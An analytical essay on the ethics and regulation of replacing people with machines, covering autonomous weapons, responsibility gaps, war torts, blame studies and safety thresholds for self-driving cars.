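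| Weight of a deliberate killing (*w*) | People's weighted total | Machines' weighted total | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | People |
| 1.5 | 9 | 10 | People |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | Machines |

A city that used a weight of 3 would choose the machines and accept two more deaths a year in order to have no murders. If the city had 100,000 residents, all equally at risk, each person's yearly chance of being killed would rise from 8 to 10 in 100,000, and residents could reasonably ask what they were getting in return for the added risk.

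Part of the answer may be that the plain count left out some effects of murder. Murders can start feuds and frighten people who were never attacked. If every two murders led to one reprisal killing on average, the people's total would be nine deaths instead of eight. The city should count these effects, but it can't then use them again as a reason to give murder extra weight.

The doctrine of double effect does not justify giving the murders extra weight either. It limits what a person may aim at, and the city does not aim at any of these deaths. The city foresees ten deaths if it buys the machines and eight if it hires people. Under the doctrine, it needs a good enough reason to accept them, and saving two lives is a reason to hire people. Thomson's and Scanlon's views imply that the murderers deserve a different response from the careless workers, but not that the city should let more people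 die to avoid employing murderers.

A weight above one requires the further claim that wrongdoing makes an outcome worse, beyond the loss of life. This claim is consistent, but a large weight leads to odd choices. Suppose a police officer can either stop a man from shooting a stranger or close a bridge that will otherwise collapse under two drivers. With a weight of 3, she should stop the gunman and let the drivers die. Most people would probably want her to close the bridge. With a weight of 1.1, she should close the bridge, but she should still prevent a murder over an accident when the same number of lives is at stake.

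The city's own responsibility could justify giving intended harm more weight or less. A worker's decision to commit murder comes between the city's choice and the death, so some people would hold the city less responsible for that death than for one caused by its machine, which would make the weight less than one. But a government that gives a soldier a gun and authority over civilians has a special duty to protect them from him. This is a better argument for extra weight, although the government also has a duty to protect civilians from the machines it arms.

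Possible victims may have reason to care how they die, because murder involves an insult as well as a death. A person might accept a slightly higher risk of a fatal accident to avoid it. But a weight of 2 means treating a 2 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident as no worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance of murder. If residents understood those numbers and still preferred the higher risk of an accident, the city would have good reason to respect their choice. It should not assume they would prefer it, because many people may care only about their chance of surviving.

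Sparrow argues that an army fails to respect its enemies' humanity if it lets a machine select them as targets, even when the machine is accurate. He admits that the strongest form of this argument requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the disrespect depends largely on convention, meaning what people understand such an attack to express. If this disrespect made each of the machines' ten deaths count for 1.2, their total would be 12, and *w* would have to exceed 3 for the machines to do better. The argument applies to weapons that select people as targets, but hardly at all to accidents such as a robotaxi skidding.

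### When anger inflates the damage

People may give murder a high weight because they misjudge how much damage deliberate harm does. Ames and Fiske (2013), two Princeton psychologists, tested this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not*. The first experiment had 80 participants, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. They read about a profit-sharing company whose chief executive made a bad investment, which cost employees part of their pay. Some participants read that he did this on purpose to make employees work harder, and others that he made a mistake. The loss was the same, but participants who thought it was deliberate judged it more damaging to the employees and their families.

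That judgement may not be a mistake, since losing money may be more upsetting if your boss meant you to lose it. The next two experiments used a judgement that was easier to check. Participants read about a town with a severe water shortage, watched a rapid series of losses on a screen, such as $80 of medical supplies and $600 of crops, and estimated the total. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, those who thought a drought was responsible were accurate to within about $100, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water overestimated by about $2,200.

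The error persisted when the researchers offered money for accurate answers. Participants also inflated the sum of the losses when they could have expressed their anger in a separate space for punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish. In Ames and Fiske's analysis, the desire to blame someone fully accounted for the effect.

The water experiments compare a deliberate act with a drought, so they cannot show whether people would also overestimate the damage if a man had diverted the water by mistake. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compares intentional harm with accidental harm. Judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated how harmful various actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers had matched the range of harms in the accidental and intentional cases, but all the groups rated the intentional ones as more harmful. Judges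 and attorneys rated accidental harm lower than the untrained group did, and intentional harm about the same. Legal training therefore does not seem to remove the difference between the two ratings, and may be associated with a larger one.

These experiments undermine one argument for giving intended harm extra weight. If people overestimate the damage from a deliberate act and then add more weight because it was deliberate, they count the intention twice. But participants in the water experiments were adding up dollars, not deaths, and anger about a murder does not change how many people died. The view that murder makes the world worse because it is wrong is a moral claim, which these experiments cannot refute.

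The results give a practical reason to measure damage before assigning blame. For instance, a panel comparing injuries caused by soldiers and by machines could rate them from medical records that omit the cause. Ames and Fiske also suggest that governments may overspend on preventing murder and terrorism compared with problems such as malnutrition. They may be right about murder, but a low death toll from terrorism would not prove that governments overspend on preventing it, because past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

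### What the person who deploys the machine knew

Whoever deploys the machines expects them to kill people, though nobody intends the deaths. If accidents happen independently and cause ten deaths a year on average, the chance of a year with no deaths is *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000, so that person is almost certain that somebody will die. A minister who opens a motorway is also almost certain of this, but we don't usually call the minister a killer. Whether someone deserves blame depends on what they knew, what they wanted and whether they had a good reason to take the risk.

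Suppose a general sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. The same deaths could involve any of four states of mind:

- **Intention:** he wanted it to attack the bus, perhaps to frighten people in the town.
- **Recklessness:** he knew that it often mistook buses for tanks, and sent it anyway without a good reason.
- **Negligence:** he did not know about the problem, but a careful general would have read the test report that described it.
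- **Reasonable risk:** he knew that it occasionally made this mistake, but every other way of stopping the tanks was more dangerous to civilians, and he had closed the road to buses.

Legal definitions do not always separate recklessness from reasonable risk-taking. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes an International Committee of the Red Cross commentary that describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Read literally, this would include a general who took a reasonable risk. Many American criminal codes avoid the problem by requiring that the risk be unjustifiable. Guilt can then depend on how many civilians human soldiers would have killed. A general who expected his machines to kill ten has a good defence if soldiers would have killed 20, but needs a different one if they would have killed eight.

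Crootof explains that a prosecutor in a war crimes case must usually show that the accused acted "willfully", meaning with intent or recklessness. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court generally requires both intent and knowledge. These requirements work fairly well when soldiers massacre a village, because the people who fired usually knew what they were doing. In one of Crootof's examples, an armed robot patrolling the sea mistakes a cruise ship for an enemy warship and sinks it. If nobody intended this or acted recklessly, no one is guilty of a war crime, even if thousands drown. She does not think anyone should be guilty of one, because criminal punishment is meant for people who have done something seriously wrong.

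Prosecutors may also struggle to convict people who did act recklessly. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove when a machine misreads its sensors or malfunctions. A commander can say he did not expect the failure, and if the machine is unpredictable, this may well be true. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that prosecutors must connect a person's intent to a particular attack, and that they are unlikely to prosecute a commander whose weapon kills people unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

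Under a separate rule, called command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that this rule would not apply to a robot's attacks, because a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so there would be no crime for its commander to prevent or punish.

Despite these problems, prosecution is possible in more cases than Crootof's cruise ship example might suggest. If a weapon has already destroyed two buses, a commander who sends it out again unchanged cannot easily claim that he did not know it might destroy a third. Prosecutors could also use test reports and exercises, like those that revealed the Patriot's identification problem before 2003. They may not need to prove that anyone intended a death, because deliberately attacking a civilian object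 is itself a war crime. They could therefore charge whoever sent the drone to the filling station in Zaporizhzhia, unless the station was a lawful military target.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine does serious harm and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that such gaps make it wrong to use fully autonomous weapons. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers after they have laid down their weapons and tried to surrender. His argument is roughly this:

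1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can normally be held responsible for the people it kills.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander is not responsible for it either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. So an army may not use fully autonomous weapons.

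Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He says that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. He also argues, on practical grounds, that armies would probably fight much less humanely if nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes.

Sparrow gives two reasons for the second premise. First, programmers may warn an army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and the army then takes on the responsibility by using it. Second, a machine that learns from experience may eventually make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

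The fourth premise depends on what counts as punishment. An army could lock a robot up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the robot could suffer and we would owe it an apology if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would just put a different person at risk, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

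The third premise is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk when he fired. He says the same about existing autonomous weapons that are merely unpredictable. His surrendering soldiers die for a different reason. He stipulates that the robot made no targeting error and had a motive, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. Only at that level of autonomy does he think it becomes unfair to blame the officer. The argument therefore does not show that ordinary malfunctions, such as mistaking a bus for a tank, create a responsibility gap. (*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.)

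Even with the more advanced robot, the officer decides whether to send it. If he knows roughly how often it attacks people who are surrendering, he can be held responsible for accepting that risk. If he has no idea, sending it is reckless. Either way, he is to blame for a bad decision, though not for murdering each victim.

Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers supports this reply. He argues that children in combat make choices their commanders don't control, but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Yet the commander is responsible for giving them guns. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat, without having to show that he controlled every shot they fired.

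The reply leaves some gaps. Suppose an officer relies on careful tests, and the weapon then kills civilians because of weather that no reasonable tester would have thought of. He was neither reckless nor negligent. An army could arrange for a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for anything its weapons do, much as ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by officials they have never met. The victims' families would then have someone to question, but it would still be unfair to send the senior officer to prison.

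Human organisations also have responsibility gaps. The inspector general who investigated the Kabul drone strike found a breakdown involving many people but no crime. American prosecutors charged one person, a former Boeing pilot, in connection with the two 737 MAX crashes, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. These cases show that using people instead of machines does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for a death. They do not refute Sparrow, who allows for occasional accidents in which nobody is to blame and objects to weapons that normally leave nobody to blame.

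Following the first premise could also lead to many more deaths. Suppose soldiers would unlawfully kill 100 civilians, while autonomous weapons would kill 50, and nobody could fairly be blamed for those 50. By Sparrow's premise, the army should use soldiers, so that twice as many civilians die but their killers can stand trial. It is hard to see how this shows more respect for the additional victims. If the prospect of a trial makes soldiers more careful, the figure of 100 already reflects that. Sparrow would have a better case if the lack of trials made armies careless with autonomous weapons, because those weapons might then kill more than 100.

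### Compensation without blame

A family can receive compensation even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Tort law covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim money. Crootof points out that tort law developed rapidly during the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many strangers whom nobody had meant to hurt. She proposes a similar law for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war for which a state would have to pay. She favours strict liability, under which the state pays even if it took reasonable care.

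Suppose a state has to pay $1 million for each civilian whom its weapons wrongly kill. A better sensor that costs $3 million a year and prevents four of these deaths a year would save the state $4 million in payments, so the state has a financial reason to buy it. If the payment were $500,000, the sensor would save $2 million, and a state that cared only about money would not buy it, letting those four people die. In either case, the families don't have to prove that anyone was careless, which could be impossible if the software is secret.

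The law already provides part of the basis for such claims. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC explains that tort law and the law of state responsibility do not require the guilty state of mind that criminal law does. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have reaffirmed that a state remains responsible for using AI in war. But this does little for a family that has no way to make the state pay. Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who says that someone wrongly targeted by a weapon has "no real legal recourse". By contrast, companies such as Volvo planned to accept full liability for accidents with driverless cars, which gives them a reason to make the cars safer.

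Human attacks can leave civilians without compensation too. Crootof (2022) emphasises in *War Torts* that nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm to civilians, however many people are hurt. If a pilot lawfully bombs an arms depot and the blast kills a family next door, international law gives the survivors no individual right to payment. A state could commit to paying families the same amount in such cases, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

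Getting states to agree would be difficult. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force. Governments sometimes prefer to pay voluntarily, as when the Pentagon offered condolence payments to relatives of the people it killed in Kabul. A rich state might also pay compensation and carry on as before. Crootof therefore wants war torts to exist alongside criminal law, so that a state could pay the families and a reckless commander could still go to prison.

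### Whom people blame when a robot kills

Asaro worries that states will blame a malfunction instead of taking responsibility for their decisions, and that commanders will feel less responsible as weapons become harder to predict. Blaming a malfunction would work better if the public were willing to blame a robot. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) used three online experiments to test whether people blame robots.

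In the first study, 145 people each read about eight accidents in places such as factories and hospitals. For each person, half the descriptions involved an "autonomous robot" and half a "machine", but they were otherwise the same for everyone. In one, a metal rod that the robot or machine was moving along a production line impaled a worker's shoulder. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines. They also thought robots had more agency, meaning abilities such as planning and self-control, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in blame. The label did not significantly affect how much they blamed the safety manager.

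The second experiment, with 143 people, found a similar difference of 0.35 points. Participants also rated whether the machines could feel anything, and gave very low ratings whichever label they saw. So they blamed a machine more when they thought it could plan, even if they did not think it could suffer. This fits poorly with Sparrow's view that a machine must be able to suffer before it can be responsible, although people's willingness to blame a robot does not show that it deserves blame.

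The third experiment was about an armed robot. Participants read that it took part in a raid to capture or kill a terrorist, on the orders of an officer and under the control of a technical operator. In unclear circumstances it fired its machine gun. The soldiers found two men dead and a wounded girl, who died later. Some of the 282 participants had read that the robot was highly sophisticated, with better sensors and less human oversight, and others that it was simpler. They then rated who was to blame for the girl's death:

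| Who was blamed | Simpler robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Participants blamed the sophisticated robot more than the simple one, but both average ratings were below 4, the middle of the scale, so they tended to disagree that the robot was to blame. They blamed the officer and the operator much more. Making the robot more sophisticated did not significantly reduce the blame for either of them, which is some evidence against Asaro's worry. But the experiment was small and could easily have missed a shift of a quarter of a point. Participants who blamed the robot more had a weak tendency to blame the officer less.

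Meier, Wylie and Laham found a clearer trade-off in *Who's to Blame?*. Their participants read about people and machines that either followed or broke a norm, in settings such as driving, medicine and war. Participants gave more blame to whichever one broke the norm, and blaming one more reduced the blame they gave the other. Dawtry and Callan changed how capable the robot seemed but did not say that it had broken a rule, which may explain why their participants did not blame the officer less. An army that wanted to protect its officers from blame might therefore do better to say that its robot had disobeyed the rules than to praise how advanced it was. Investigators should check such a claim against what the officers knew when they sent the robot.

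## How reliable a machine must be before it replaces a person

No machine is perfectly reliable, so a regulator or an army that wants to replace people with machines has to decide how many failures to accept. To compare the four main proposals for deciding this, suppose a city's drivers have 100 serious crashes a year. They all drive the same distance, but the worst tenth have 70 of the crashes. If everybody drove like the other nine tenths, there would be about 33 crashes (30 ÷ 0.9).

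| The machine must be | Crashes allowed each year if machines did all the driving |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average person | 99 |
| As safe as a careful and competent person | 33 |
| Several times safer than average (here, five) | 20 |
| As reliable as its makers can reasonably make it | No fixed number |

The number of crashes a machine prevents depends on whom it replaces. This weakens the argument that any machine safer than the average person should be accepted because every crash it prevents is a gain. Suppose a city has 100 crashes a year, of which the worst tenth of drivers cause 70 and the rest cause 30. A machine that is 10 percent safer than average would cause 90 if it did all the driving. If only the worst tenth switch to it, 9 crashes replace their 70, and the city's total falls to 39. If only the careful nine tenths switch, 81 crashes replace their 30, and the total rises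 to 151.

A machine as safe as a careful driver would not add crashes, no matter who switched to it. But it is hard to check that a machine is that safe, because nobody can directly measure the crash rate of careful drivers.

Requiring a machine to be several times safer than the average driver leaves room for measurement error. Suppose a machine's crash rate on real roads turns out to be twice its rate in tests. A machine that seemed five times safer than the average driver would still be two and a half times safer, but one that seemed 10 percent safer would be 80 percent more dangerous. The objection is that people keep dying in ordinary crashes while engineers work towards the higher standard.

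British safety law has long required employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A city that applied this rule to its driverless cars would have to correct a fault that endangers wheelchair users if the correction was cheap, even if the cars were already five times safer than human drivers. However, the rule doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Engineers could do everything reasonable and still produce a machine that has 150 crashes a year, so the rule makes sense only alongside one of the other thresholds.

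### The careful and competent driver in British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The act requires a vehicle to travel to "an acceptably safe standard" but sets no crash rate. Officials judge that standard for the places and circumstances in which the vehicle will drive. These provisions had not come into force by June 2026.

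The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles that month in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft proposes holding the vehicles to the standard of careful and competent drivers. It does not propose a higher standard because nobody has defined one and the department expects that demanding one would delay the benefits. A draft United Nations regulation, which could come into force in early 2027, uses the same standard. When an earlier government proposed this standard, 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent were against. Some critics wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

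The department would address the measurement problem by testing how a vehicle drives instead of counting its crashes. Officials would assess how well it controls its movements, notices hazards, obeys traffic rules, responds to other road users and adapts to conditions. The department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will also be as safe as those drivers. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the British technology trade association techUK, supports assessing behaviours rather than setting numerical targets.

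This reasoning works better for people than for machines. A driving examiner can watch a learner for less than an hour and then reasonably let her drive anywhere in the country, because a person who can spot a cyclist on a sunny morning can almost certainly recognise one in fancy dress. A machine that passed the same test might not, and every copy of it would have the same fault. A machine therefore needs to be judged on its crash record as well as on a test of its behaviour. The act partly provides for this by requiring the transport secretary to assess each year how the vehicles have performed.

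Two of the ten draft principles address problems that a simple comparison of averages would miss. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, such as people in wheelchairs, and comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable locations and circumstances. The choice of area greatly affected Waymo's results in San Francisco. Parliament still has to approve the final version of the principles.

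### What it costs to wait

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many people would die while the United States waited for better self-driving cars. Their model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), calculates annual road deaths in a future with self-driving cars and in one without them. The user has to supply estimates of how fast the cars will improve, how many people will buy them, how much people will drive and how much safer ordinary cars will become, among other figures.

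They ran the model for 500 sets of assumptions and compared three policies, which would allow the cars to be sold once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average driver. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes their finding that, in the long term, the 10 percent policy saved more lives than the stricter ones under every set of assumptions, in many cases by more than half a million. In the short term, it saved more under nearly all of them.

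RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example. Suppose cars that are 10 percent safer than people go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and do 80 percent of American driving by 2060. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. If regulators instead wait for nearly perfect cars, sales begin in 2040. People buy those cars more readily, so they do 80 percent of the driving within 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company that develops autonomous vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the work.)

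A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter most. It assumes that human drivers would kill 40,000 people every year, and that the cars' share of driving and their safety both rise linearly between RAND's dates. On these assumptions, early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves about 430,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumes that people will drive more, but the ratio between them is almost the same. The table shows how the results change when one assumption changes.

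| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 with early release | Lives saved by 2070 by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's dates | 840,000 | 430,000 |
| The early cars never improve | 96,000 | 430,000 |
| Waiting takes 6 years instead of 20 | 840,000 | 835,000 |
| A ban removes the early cars from 2030 until after 2070 | 18,000 | 430,000 |

Early release does better only if the cars keep improving. RAND expects this because the software learns from the miles the cars drive, so it improves faster with more cars on the road. But in RAND's example, early release makes the cars 90 percent safer only about five years sooner. Most of the additional lives are saved because people start buying the cars 20 years earlier. If developers could make nearly perfect cars in six years with small fleets and simulations, waiting would cause almost no additional deaths.

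By January 2025, the cars in Waymo's small fleet had injury crashes far less often than human drivers did, although nobody had first sold millions of less safe self-driving cars. This is evidence against the view that the public must accept machines barely better than people to get much better ones. However, Waymo had worked on the technology for more than a decade, and its results apply to surface streets in a few cities.

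RAND's comparison also depends on who buys the cars. Kalra and Groves don't list the type of driver who switches as an input, although a user could represent it indirectly by changing how safe the remaining drivers are. If careful drivers bought the early cars and dangerous drivers kept their old ones, cars that were 10 percent safer than the average driver could increase deaths at first, as in the city with 151 crashes.

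### What a worse tail would do

A small chance of a very large disaster matters most when machines are only slightly safer than people on average. Suppose self-driving cars do a tenth of American driving, on which human drivers would kill 4,000 people a year. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 400 lives a year. But if there is also a 1 percent chance each year that a shared fault or a hacker causes the cars to kill 40,000 people, that adds an expected 400 deaths a year, which cancels the benefit. Cars that are 90 percent safer would save 3,600 lives a year, so the chance of the disaster would have to reach 9 percent a year to cancel the benefit.

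The public reaction could do more damage than the disaster. Suppose a disaster in 2030 could lead to a ban lasting until after 2070, and waiting for better cars would eliminate that risk. With RAND's dates, early release still saves more lives on average unless the chance of a ban is above about 50 percent. If the disaster itself kills 100,000 people, that threshold drops only to 44 percent, because a 40-year ban would cause several hundred thousand deaths.

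Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and cause "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her conclusion is more cautious than the 500 model runs alone would support, and it makes the threshold depend on what the public will accept.

### What people demand

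For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China, asking some about human-driven vehicles and the rest about self-driving ones. Participants rated the acceptability of risks described in statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with frequencies that varied from common to very rare. For each type of vehicle, the researchers fitted a curve showing how acceptance fell as deaths became more frequent. They used the curves to estimate the frequency of deaths that a given share of people would accept, which was four to five times lower for self-driving vehicles.

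Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found similar results. Averaged over different levels of acceptance, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, and the ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The participants did not accept the risk from real drivers either, so these ratios do not mean that people would accept a machine four or five times safer than real drivers. Half of the Koreans would accept about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving and 0.22 from self-driving, but Korea's actual rate was 8.5. By that standard, self-driving cars would have to be about 38 times safer than Korean roads were at the time, and the Chinese answers imply 376 times. People in both countries travel by road despite these risks, so their answers are a poor guide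 to what they would tolerate in practice.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested whether people demand very safe machines because they overrate their own driving. They asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half considered a self-driving car, and the rest considered one with a human driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average. The median participant estimated that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Participants who gave higher estimates demanded safer cars.

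Most drivers could truthfully give the 66 percent answer, so it is weaker evidence of inflated self-regard than Shariff and colleagues take it to be. In the city where a tenth of drivers have 70 of the 100 crashes, the other nine tenths would be right to say that crashes would fall by two thirds if everyone drove like them. A second survey provides better evidence. In it, 896 people ranked themselves among American drivers, and the median participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of them. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median, so many of the participants must have been wrong.

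In the third study, researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. This group then ranked their own driving about 12 percentage points lower. They also lowered the standard they demanded of a human driver, but did not significantly lower the one for a self-driving car. Overconfidence may therefore explain less of the demand for safe machines than the first two surveys suggest.

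People's dislike of harm from safety devices, which Koehler and Gershoff (2003) call betrayal aversion, may also matter. Shariff and colleagues describe the pair's experiments, in which participants awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. A self-driving car that its makers promote as a way to save lives could provoke the same reaction when it kills someone.

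Whether the vaccine choice is a mistake depends on how common the disease is. If all 10,000 vaccinated people are exposed, the preferred vaccine fails to protect 200 of them, while the other fails to protect 100 and harms one. If only 50 are exposed, the preferred vaccine fails to protect one person on average, while the other fails to protect 0.5 and still harms one. People who chose the preferred vaccine because they expected never to be exposed were right. The choice is clearly a bias only for people who knew they were likely to be exposed.

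People can also be more lenient with machines than with humans. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) asked people about cases in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less than the person. Someone who refuses to ride in an automated car may still, as a juror, be too lenient with the company that made it.

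### Which demands are reasonable

A careful driver has good reason to reject a car that is only slightly safer than average. In the city with 100 crashes, a careful driver crashes at a third of the average rate, so a car 10 percent safer than average would make her 2.7 times as likely to crash (0.9 ÷ 0.333). The third study's participants, by contrast, demanded more of a machine than of a human driver even when the safety ratings meant the same thing. On average, they would ride with a person safer than 68 percent of drivers but wanted a machine safer than 79 percent.

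One explanation is that they did not believe the machine's rating. Liu and colleagues described either a taxi driver or a self-driving car with average safety to 292 Chinese students. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car, and lower trust, not fear, explained the difference. Distrust can be reasonable when a manufacturer supplies the figures and there is no agreed way to check them.

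Reasonable doubt about a maker's safety claims is unlikely to justify requiring the claimed danger to be a fifth of what a passenger would accept from a human driver. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the claim is right and a 10 percent chance that the machine is ten times as dangerous as claimed. She should then expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the claimed danger, so the claimed danger should be about half of what she would accept from a human driver. To justify a factor of five, she would have to think there was a 10 percent chance that the machine was 41 times as dangerous as claimed.

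The risk that many cars will fail together is not a good reason for a passenger to demand more reliability either. If two taxis give her the same chance of dying, she is equally safe in both, whether or not other passengers would die at the same moment. A regulator has a reason to care about that risk because it is responsible for all the passengers.

Regulators also have a practical reason to take unreasonable demands seriously, because a safer car saves nobody if people refuse to use it. The Department for Transport cites research by DG Cities, a British consultancy, which found that setting a standard above that of a careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support. But regulators should also consider pedestrians, who may die because other people refuse to give up driving. People's willingness to ride in Waymo's cars doesn't show how much safety they require, because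 those cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. The same people may still refuse a car that is 10 percent safer.

### When the people at risk gain nothing

A passenger accepts some danger in return for a journey, and a pedestrian benefits if robotaxis replace drunk drivers, but a civilian near an enemy target may get nothing in return for the risk from an autonomous weapon. In "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the tolerable failure rate for such a weapon depends on who bears the risk and who benefits, and that governments have a duty to regulate the weapons' design accordingly. They judge autonomous weapons by whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and think that some could pass this test. They reject Sparrow's view that a responsibility gap makes autonomous weapons impermissible.

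The argument can be set out like this:

1. Every weapon sometimes kills people whom it should not.
2. Using machines instead of soldiers transfers some risks from one group of people to another.
3. It is unfair to make people bear more risk only so that others can be safer.
4. So an army may use an autonomous weapon only if it does not increase the risk to people who gain nothing from it.

Suppose an army could capture a town either with soldiers, losing 30 of them and killing 20 civilians, or with autonomous weapons, losing nobody and killing 25 civilians. The weapons would cut deaths from 50 to 25, so someone who only adds up deaths would use them. On the argument about fairness, the army should not use them, because five more civilians would die so that 30 soldiers could live. Unlike the civilians, the soldiers are armed and, in many armies, chose a job they knew was dangerous.

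The third premise seems hard to defend as an absolute rule when the numbers are further apart. If the weapons would save 3,000 soldiers and kill one more civilian, many people would think the army should use them, especially if the soldiers were conscripts. The premise is more plausible as a reason to give an added risk to civilians more weight than an equal reduction in risk to soldiers.

The result also depends on what the army would do without the weapons. A weapon that meets the threshold in each battle may still fail it over a whole war if it leads the army to attack more often. Suppose the army would attack ten towns with soldiers and kill 20 civilians in each, or 200 in total. Because losing a machine matters less than losing a soldier, it attacks 15 towns with machines and kills 15 civilians in each, or 225 in total. Civilians in the first ten towns are safer, but those in the other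 five face a danger they would have escaped. They can reasonably say that their danger should be compared with no attack at all.

Some civilians gain from autonomous weapons. People in a city under missile attack may welcome a battery that fires automatically, even if it sometimes shoots down the wrong aircraft, because a slower system would let more missiles through. But the people aboard the aircraft bear much of that risk and may get less of the benefit. The three people whom the Russian drone killed in Zaporizhzhia gained nothing from it, so no failure rate could have made the attack fair to them.

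If the civilians cannot refuse the risk or inspect the weapon, it seems fair to make the army prove that the weapon is no more dangerous to them than soldiers are. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target 5 percent of the time. The weapon would have to complete 59 independent tests without attacking a wrong target to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below 5 percent (0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.05). If soldiers were wrong 1 percent of the time, it would have to complete 299 to show that its rate was below theirs. An army could run that many tests, but the result would be convincing only if the test conditions resembled those of the war.

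Governments have limited the failure rates of weapons before, but a limit protects civilians only if the military is willing to go without weapons that exceed it. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 percent of their explosives unexploded, since unexploded ones can kill civilians years later. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because it did not have enough munitions that met the standard.

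### What the rules for weapons require

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate for autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each attack, so a commander might exercise that judgement by choosing where and when to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets. The weapons must also go through realistic testing, and their designers must minimise the chance and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Senior officials must review many types before development and again before use.

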